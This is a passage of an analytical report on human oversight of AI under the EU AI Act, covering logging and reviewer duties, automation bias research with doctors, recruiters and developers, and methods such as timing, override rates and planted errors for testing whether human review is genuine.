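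These reviewers must also be identifiable. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the log to record at least when each use of the system began and ended, which database it searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

Suppose a football stadium's cameras match a visitor's face with a photograph of a banned fan. Two stewards must each check the identification before anyone turns him away. If he complains, an authority can identify both stewards from the log and question them, but the log would not record whether the second steward just trusted the first.

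The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a wrong match can lead to arrest or deportation. The exception makes it unclear whether the log must name an officer who checks a match alone, because the logging rule refers to verification under Article 14(5).

The Act's preamble justifies the stricter rule by the significant consequences of an incorrect match. A wrong credit score or a rejected job application can also have significant consequences, so this does not explain why the rule applies only to matches. A better explanation is that a face match is a single claim that two people can check independently against the same pictures. Two recruiters may disagree about who deserves an interview without either being wrong, and requiring both to read every application would double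 the cost.

These are good reasons not to require two reviewers everywhere, but they don't justify leaving the one reviewer unnamed. Recruiters and loan officers usually log in to the software they use, so recording which account confirmed a rejection would take very little effort. Employees might object that employers would use the records to monitor them. Lawmakers accepted that risk for the stewards when they wrote the Act, and they could have limited how employers use the records.

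### Later dates and a softer training duty

The duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes unexpected difficulty in complying to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

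Some systems will be exempt for longer. Under the final text published by the Council of the EU, the rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to later copies of the same model. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Software companies update their products often, which should limit how long the exemption lasts, but the exemption gives them a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

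The amending regulation also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which already applies to all providers and deployers. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development" of it, but do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and put an extra burden on smaller firms.

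This change leaves Article 26 intact, so the overseer of a high-risk system will still need competence and training. Until December 2027, however, an employer whose recruiters misunderstand their hiring tool can more easily defend itself under the AI Act by showing that it offered them a course, even if they learned little from it.

### Fines and enforcers

A company that breaches Article 14 or Article 26 will face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, the same as a publisher that fails to label AI-generated text. The July amendments extended the lower cap for small firms to somewhat larger companies. The provider or deployer is liable for the fine, even if an employee oversaw the system badly on its behalf, and the employee is not.

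National market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office is exclusively responsible for certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose AI model by the model's developer, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office supervises a deployer of these systems only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

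If a company sells a hiring tool built on its own language model, the AI Office will examine the tool and a national authority will examine the employer using it. Poor oversight could result from a confusing screen, an excessive workload or both, so each authority might see only part of the problem. The regulation requires them to cooperate.

The AI Office's inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations, and the Office can order a company to preserve documents. It has five years to act against a violation. But the minimum period for keeping logs is six months, so a company may have deleted them before the Office orders it to preserve them.

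### Whether awareness of automation bias is enforceable

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act identifies a real problem in automation bias but gives the wrong company most of the responsibility for it. To their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The Act mentions it only in the provider's duties, yet people's reliance on a machine depends on their tiredness, workload, training and accountability for the result as well as on the machine's design. The deployer has far more control over these human factors than the provider.

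Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by interpretation. They argue that the overseer's competence and training should be understood in light of Article 14, so deployers must also address automation bias as far as they control its causes. That reading is plausible, but a deployer could reply that legislators mentioned automation bias in one article but not the other.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that awareness is enough. A provider might display a notice about over-reliance at login and consider its duty done. A slower pace of work or a simpler task could prevent more errors without making anyone more aware of their bias, but the wording on bias mentions only awareness. They argue that a provider must find out whether its measures work, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. Their argument is strong, because otherwise a provider could comply by displaying a warning that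 everyone ignores.

Proving a violation would still be difficult. A single decision rarely shows that automation bias influenced it, and re-creating the review as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence. A psychologist could examine what the provider told the overseers, or look for signs of inattention in the timing of the overseers' decisions.

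Even an expert may not know what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider promises that its hiring tool will select minority groups at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaks the provider's promise, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who accepts the list may have deferred to the software, or she may have considered the candidates and found the selection fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios, so her acceptance is weak evidence of either.

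The awareness duty could encourage bad design. A provider that fears a fine for over-reliance might make its tool mark every result as uncertain, leading recruiters to overrule good recommendations as well as bad ones. Those mistakes would harm the employer and the applicants.

These objections are most serious when an authority tries to prove what a recruiter was thinking, which it may not need to do. If her employer gave her no training or an impossible workload, the authority can rely on Article 26 without showing that she was biased.

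Another gap is that the Act lets a provider decide for itself that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment. Article 14 then does not apply. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people can rely too heavily on supporting software too.

### The unfinished technical standard

European standards bodies are writing technical standards that should tell providers in more detail how to comply. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was published in Germany on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment there until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that the related standards on logging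 were also unfinished in June.

The draft's table of contents has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. If the final version requires providers to test their systems with realistic users, it will answer part of Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism. They want the standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias, but they expect the cost to limit enthusiasm for testing every oversight arrangement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also describes a choice between simple checklists and expensive experiments.

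For biometric identification, DIN lists sections on blocking unreviewed matches and on keeping reviewers independent of one another. Following them could prevent the second steward from seeing the first one's answer. But according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It will probably give an employer that buys a finished tool less help in deciding how many applications one recruiter can oversee.

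Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published non-binding guidance for the meantime. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) includes "forced error" among its awareness measures.

### The case for flexible wording

AESIA illustrates the Act with two systems, a smart insulin pump and one that grants public aid. An official can spend twenty minutes reviewing an aid application, but nobody can approve every adjustment a pump makes overnight. Article 14 has to apply to both, which is the best argument for its general wording.

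Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this flexibility to the principle of proportionality. The EU's expert group on AI had suggested that intensive testing could compensate for weaker human supervision, and the Commission wanted the strength of oversight to depend on a system's purpose and effects. Griesel and Matschak, who wrote before the Act became law, add that providers have little room to argue for light supervision, because the duty covers only systems that legislators already consider high-risk.

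Exact rules could also waste time. If the Act required three minutes for each job application, a recruiter would have to spend that long even on applicants who plainly lacked a required licence. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a fixed list of measures would miss important differences between workplaces, especially while the research is unsettled.

Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. That is a good reason to let employers choose how they review applications, but a much weaker one for letting them keep no record of who reviewed them, because a rule requiring the reviewer's name, the date and the result would not dictate the method.

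### Inspecting a hiring tool

Suppose a logistics company buys a hiring tool that first goes on sale in January 2028, too late for the exemption for older systems. The tool ranks 1,500 applicants for warehouse jobs and recommends rejecting 1,200 of them. The company has assigned Ilse, a recruiter, to oversee the tool, and she confirms all 1,200 rejections in two eight-hour days. One rejected applicant, Tomas, has a valid foreign forklift certificate that the tool did not recognise.

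Tomas has reason to suspect the software because deployers must tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains. Deployers must give this notice even when a human reviews the output, although human review can remove the need to label a published text under Article 50(4). Tomas complains to the national authority, and an inspector asks for documents.

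| Document | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's technical documentation | How accurate the tool should be, including for particular groups | How well it worked at this company |
| Provider's instructions | What the company should have known about the tool's limits and the oversight it needed | Whether Ilse read them |
| Written assignment of oversight | That the company chose Ilse and authorised her to overrule the tool | Whether her manager discouraged her from doing so |
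| Training records | What the company taught her, and when | Whether she could apply it |
| System logs | When the tool scored Tomas and, if it records this, which account confirmed the result | Whether Ilse read his application |
| Work schedules and application counts | The most time she could have spent | How she divided that time |
| Notices to staff and applicants | That the company disclosed its use of AI | Whether anyone reviewed the results |

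The company may not have all of these. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that firms often use an organisational chart as proof that they assigned oversight. A chart would show that Ilse works in recruitment, but not that anyone told her to check the rankings or gave her authority to change them.

The schedules show that Ilse had at most 48 seconds for each rejection. That was enough time to notice a missing licence, but hardly enough to find out whether a foreign certificate was valid. Her perfect agreement with the tool is therefore suspicious, though it would be less so if most of the 1,200 applicants had no certificate at all.

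The inspector's best evidence may come from reading the provider's instructions alongside the schedules, because without the instructions the case would look like nothing more than a recruiter's mistake. If the provider warned in the instructions that the tool misreads foreign certificates and told employers to check them by hand, but the schedules left Ilse no time to do that, the company probably breached Article 26, and the inspector would not need to prove that she suffered from automation bias. If the provider knew of the weakness and never mentioned it, much of the fault would lie with the provider.

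Tomas could also turn to a national equality body if he suspected discrimination against foreign applicants. Under the July amendments, these bodies can obtain AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or the company if necessary.

Even complete documentation would not settle whether, under the GDPR, a human made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier argue from *SCHUFA* that a decision can still count as automated when both companies have met their AI Act duties. Tomas could therefore try to contest the result under Article 22 of the GDPR if Ilse had simply followed the ranking.

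## What experiments show about human reviewers

More time and clearer authority would have helped Tomas only if a recruiter can recognise a hiring tool's mistakes. In experiments, even experts with time to think often miss such mistakes. They also reject a good deal of correct advice, so human review can make decisions worse as well as better.

### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, that tested whether human oversight stops discrimination. The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made twelve choices between two applicants. The human-resources professionals chose whom to hire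 for an arithmetic task, and the bankers chose whom to trust with a small loan. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that used neither. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

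Despite the warning, participants followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet these professionals often did not follow the software's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute their behaviour to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias. The software's bias still influenced whom the reviewers chose, and they overrode the fair system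 partly to suit their own preferences. An inspector who looked only at the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, would have missed both problems and approved of the reviewers' independence.

The experiment gave human reviewers no chance to use what may be their main advantage, judging an applicant's particular situation. They had the same few facts about each applicant as the software, such as age, income and an interview score. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they were most useful for this kind of judgment. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, so an employer who wants recruiters to resist a biased tool probably has to make that company policy. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the tool.

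### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

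| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures can't be used to predict error rates in a hospital, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30 per cent of the later ones wrong. A hospital would probably stop using a product that was wrong so often. A more accurate product would mislead doctors less often, though they might also be less alert to its errors.

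A pilot study of chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found a similar effect. Without AI, radiologists missed 2.7 per cent of abnormalities. When the AI result wrongly indicated no abnormality, they missed between 20.7 and 33 per cent, depending on the experimental condition.

The harm was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which compared participants' readings of radiographic images before and after they saw AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). Forming an opinion before seeing the feedback may have protected them, which would support Green's suggestion that people record their own judgement first. But the images and participants also differed from those in the other experiments, so the comparison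 is only suggestive.

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which a reviewer may find harder to doubt than a numerical category. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

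Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for the quality of their reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for doctors given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That is an average across all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with flawed recommendations, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted it.

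The trial was small, and the error rate was artificially high. Its result is still a problem for any law that treats training as proof of competence. An employer could have produced a training certificate for each of these doctors, and an inspector checking for trained overseers would have found nothing wrong.

Doctors did much better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's medical model AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of its responses, but often described them as mild. In some, AMIE had assumed the patient's sex or mentioned a feature of a heart scan that was not in the results. The cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall.

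A cardiologist can find that kind of mistake by comparing the response with the patient's file, as a judge can find an invented case by searching a database. But to reject a plausible but wrong diagnosis, she has to work out a better one. This probably explains some of the difference between the two trials. It also suggests that a duty to check specific facts against a source will work better than a general duty to exercise judgement.

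### Warnings, explanations and a second person

An early experiment supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias, as the EU AI Act envisages, is enough. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes 80 students who did a simplified flight task, half of them with software that alerted them to events and recommended responses. The software failed to report six of 100 events. Students with the software missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the software gave wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

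The students relied on the software even though they knew that it was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. They even underestimated it, estimating that it reported about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent. But they got more right over the whole task than students who worked without it, so removing the software would have been the wrong remedy.

A warning about the particular output may help more than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy record and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly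 be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The ratings were an average from three other language models, so software did part of the checking, and a doctor who simply followed the traffic light would add little independent judgment.

Explanations can make reviewers more willing to accept AI advice, whether or not it is correct. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found this effect with written reasons in a study of tutoring decisions, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found it when comparing simpler and richer displays of AI advice. In the second study, participants accepted 67.8 per cent of correct advice with the simplest display and 77.4 per cent with the richest, but the share of incorrect advice they overrode fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. The richer displays did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. A provider who adds explanations to satisfy a duty of oversight could therefore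 make nominal review more likely.

Adding a second reviewer is also less of a safeguard than it seems. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight-simulation study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. This is a reason for caution about the AI Act's two-person rule for face matches, but it doesn't test the rule directly, because the crews made decisions together and the Act requires two separate verifications.

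### Whether accountability makes people check

Lawmakers often hope that people will examine an output more carefully if they must answer for it. Experiments support this for some kinds of accountability.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in a simulated modern cockpit. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automated systems. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and the causation may run the other way, since careful people may feel more responsible.

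Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed this up in 2000 with another flight simulation. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect of accountability therefore seems to depend on what people are accountable for. Accountability for accuracy gives a reviewer a reason to look at other evidence, which accountability for speed does not. Cigna scored its medical directors each month on how many cases they completed, and more accountability of that kind would be very unlikely to have made them read the claims.

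*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment in which 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated battle with the help of software that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse software made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. The result is encouraging, although it comes from a small group of students doing an unfamiliar task.

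Kupfer and colleagues asked people to preselect job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants received only general information, some read that the system could make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more, and people who checked more chose more suitable applicants. Telling people they were responsible did not make them check more.

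These results are easier to reconcile if accountability depends on reviewers expecting to be questioned. An on-screen statement about responsibility is easy to ignore, particularly if nobody has ever followed up on it. The certificate that Utah police officers sign could have the same weakness. A lawyer in the Ninth Circuit has more reason to worry, because the judges may look up every case he cites.

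The experiments described here did not threaten anyone with a large fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence, so they cannot show how large a penalty has to be, or whether personal liability would work better than a manager who regularly discusses mistakes with staff. But they suggest that liability will work best if reviewers know about it before they start and if it depends on how accurately they check.

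Holding reviewers liable also cannot give them an ability they lack. Nothing indicates that the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were careless. A rule that punished every mistaken approval would punish many conscientious doctors. It would also encourage reviewers to reject good outputs if doing so carried no risk. A fairer rule would make the reviewer liable only for skipping a defined step that she had the time and means to take, such as opening the patient's record or reading a cited case.

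### When output doubles

People in experiments usually have more time than people at work. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while Ilse had at most 48 seconds per rejected applicant. In *AI Knows Best?*, participants spent longer on tasks when they had AI help, perhaps because they were trying to do well in a study. The researchers wondered whether overloaded teachers would skip the explanations and follow the AI.

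Software companies offer the best evidence of how human reviewers behave under pressure, because their systems record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed. They reached the target in the tenth month.

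| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one other person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's output grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold.

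A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing to add. AI-written changes also attracted about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable changes by the same developers, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to completion. Reviewers still cared about AI-written code, but there was more code than they could examine.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues reasonably read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It could also mean that much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or that AI reviewers were catching what people had caught before.

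However, the measure can miss many faults. Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change, and fewer people were now reading the code. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and developers may never reverse code that is merely hard to maintain. They can also repair a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that developers who completed an AI-written change were no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the following week or two. But they could not see whether a fix touched the same files, and their test did not count repairs by other developers. The number of reversals per developer rose by about 40 per cent, but total output rose faster, which kept down the share of changes reversed.

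The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so its experience may not be typical. Data from open-source projects are broader but cruder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who automated most heavily, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

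Both studies suggest that volume is the main threat to review, more than any special carelessness about AI. They also come from software development, where missed errors do unusually little harm because a programmer can reverse a faulty change in minutes. When a careless denial leaves a patient untreated for weeks, that time cannot be recovered.

### When the human check makes decisions worse

A legal duty of review can reduce accuracy if the AI is usually right and the reviewer often overrules it wrongly. The best-known support for this objection comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. In one example from the analysis, AI alone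 detected fake reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, and accuracy fell when people made the final decision (Clark, 2024, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*).

The pattern had exceptions. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, the tasks where combining people and AI is most likely to succeed include those in which people outperform the AI and those that involve creating content. The experiments also predate today's models. AI has improved much faster than human reviewers, so people are probably the better judges in fewer tasks now.

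More recent studies have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 American doctors access to a language model while they diagnosed written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had access gained almost nothing from advice that could have helped them a great deal. However, the written cases already contained the relevant facts, and gathering those facts is much of a doctor's job in a real clinic.

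In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. In every 1,000 decisions, participants correctly overrode it 97 times and wrongly overrode it 208 times. As a result, the participants' final decisions were right in about 639 cases, compared with 750 for the AI alone.

The general condition is simple. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Review improves accuracy only if

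*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In that experiment, participants caught about 39 per cent of the AI's errors (*c*) and spoiled about 28 per cent of its correct outputs (*f*). To break even, they could have spoiled no more than 13 per cent of the correct outputs. An overconfident reviewer does more harm when the system is more accurate. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time and people caught the same share of its errors, they could spoil only about one correct output in 250 before doing more harm than good.

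There are good replies to this objection. The formula depends on which errors people catch, and a reviewer with information that the software lacks can have a high *c* and a very low *f*. For example, an officer who was at the scene knows who pushed whom, if he remembers it correctly. The cardiologists' results show that combining human and software judgment this way can work. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest designing oversight so that people override the software based on things only a human can judge. Letting a person overrule the software when both have the same six facts is a poor way to combine their strengths.

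The formula also treats every mistake as equally serious, but the law does not. California requires a doctor to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, but not when it approves care. If a doctor overrules a correct denial, the insurer pays for an unnecessary test, whereas overruling a wrong denial gets a patient treatment. Legislators can reasonably accept several unnecessary tests to prevent one wrongful denial, even if the total number of errors rises.

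Accuracy may not be the only purpose of human review. Crootof and colleagues list other roles, including giving reasons and bearing responsibility, that still require a person even if the software is more accurate. These roles are a good reason to require an identifiable person who understands the decision, but a weaker reason to let that person overrule every output on instinct. Where the AI is demonstrably more accurate, a law could require reviewers to give a specific reason for departing from its output, such as a document the system was not given.

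## How to test whether review is real

An approval looks the same in the records whether or not the reviewer examined the output, so an inspector needs other evidence. Six kinds are available, but each has a weakness that a careless reviewer or hurried employer can exploit.

| Evidence | What it can detect | How people can game it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the text | Leave items open while doing something else | Very low if the software already keeps times |
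| Override rate | Reviewers who never disagree | Reject a few outputs at random | Very low, but useless without an estimate of how often the AI errs |
| Edits | Which passages a reviewer changed | Reword sentences that were fine | Cheap to store, slow to assess |
| Planted errors | Whether reviewers catch known mistakes | Learn to recognise the plants, or reject everything | Moderate, because somebody has to write believable mistakes and stop them from taking effect |
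| Independent second review | Mistakes that the reviewer missed | Show the second reviewer the first one's answer | High, because it repeats the work |
| Questioning the reviewer | Whether she understands the output and can explain her decision | Rehearse, or let AI write the answers | High, and impractical for every item |

Suppose a news site employs two editors and publishes 400 AI-drafted articles a day, each 2,000 words long. One editor, Nora, approves her 200 articles in an eight-hour shift without changing anything.

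### How fast a person can read

Nora has 2.4 minutes for each article, so she would have to read 833 words a minute to finish it. In 2019 the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed an article takes 8.4 minutes, and Nora could finish 57 in a shift if she took no breaks and checked no facts. At 400 words a minute she could finish 96. Nora therefore approved more than half of the articles without reading them in full, although we can't tell which ones from this calculation.

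The total review time recorded for a shift is better evidence than the time recorded for any single article, because the length of the shift is fixed. If a reviewer opens twenty articles at once to make each review look slow, the recorded times will add up to more than the eight hours she worked. The same kind of calculation showed that Cigna's doctors spent too little time on claims to have reviewed them properly.

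Reviewers may not pay enough attention even when records show they had enough time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, describes a study of airport baggage screeners in which detection of prohibited items began to decline after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. Checking articles is a different task, and the initial drop was only 2 per cent. But an inspector who finds that an editor had nine minutes for each article should also ask how many hours she worked without a change of task.

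### When a reviewer never disagrees

Nora's override rate was zero. Whether that is suspicious depends on how many articles she saw and how often the AI makes mistakes. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, and the mistakes occur independently, the probability that *n* outputs contain none is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each article has a 2 per cent chance of containing an error, the chance that 100 articles contain none is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13 per cent. A perfect reviewer would then have nothing to reject, so zero overrides in 100 articles is only weak evidence that the reviewer isn't checking. The chance of no errors falls below 5 per cent at 149 articles, and for Nora's 200 it is 1.8 per cent.

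If 2 per cent of articles contain errors, a genuine reviewer who catches 80 per cent of them would make no corrections in 100 articles about 20 per cent of the time, and in 200 articles about 4 per cent of the time. At that error rate, Nora's record is fairly strong evidence against her. But if only one article in 200 is wrong, a full shift of 200 articles contains no errors 37 per cent of the time. An inspector therefore can't interpret the override rate without knowing the error rate, and the company's estimate of the error rate may come from the reviewers whose work is in doubt.

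Utah has published figures of this kind for a pilot in which Doctronic's software recommends prescription renewals. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 per cent. The software also passed some cases to a physician instead of recommending a renewal, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of those. Disagreement in both directions suggests that somebody looked at the cases, but it does not show that the renewals they agreed with were correct.

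The disagreements are more informative when sorted by importance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic has given the state analyses that grade disagreements by medical risk, from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A reviewer who rejected one case in ten at random, to avoid a suspiciously high agreement rate, would produce many disagreements that had no medical reason.

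### Edits, and reviewers who make too many

If an organisation keeps the first draft, as California's police must, the edits show which parts of the text a reviewer worked on. Correcting a vote count to match the council's minutes is good evidence that the reviewer checked that sentence, while changing "begin" to "start" shows only that they saw the word.

If her employer or an inspector counted edits, Nora could change one word in every article and appear to have reviewed all 200. This would waste her time and could introduce mistakes, since a synonym in a medical or legal text may not mean quite the same thing. That is a good argument against any target for edits or overrides, but a much weaker one against keeping the edits and reading a sample of them, because a person who compares twenty articles with their sources will soon notice whether the changes correct anything. Such a comparison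 takes several hours of skilled work, while counting edits by computer takes almost no effort, so a hurried regulator will be tempted to rely on the count.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that a tester puts into a reviewer's queue to see whether she catches it. The tester doesn't need to know how often the AI errs. Suppose the site's owner gives Nora five articles with false vote counts, along with the minutes that contradict them. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of such errors would miss all five with probability 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about once in 3,000 tests, so bad luck would be a very poor explanation if Nora missed them all.

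A reviewer who misses all five planted errors might still have tried. A careful reviewer who can spot only half of such errors would miss five in a row about 3 per cent of the time, and the chance is higher if all five fall in the same blind spot. Five planted errors can expose a reviewer who doesn't read the outputs, but they give little information about how well a reviewer reads.

Airports have the most experience with this method. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real luggage, a technique called threat image projection. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the object was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted picture. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a minimum, and at many airports they may return to work only after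 passing an image test.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examined nearly 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport had also run covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners' scores on the projected images predicted how well they did in the covert tests, which is the best evidence that planted errors measure how well people catch real ones. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

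The study also shows how many tests it takes to judge an individual. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill and not chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. That is adequate for a first impression. For decisions with consequences for the person, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. They use a standard formula for how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times longer:

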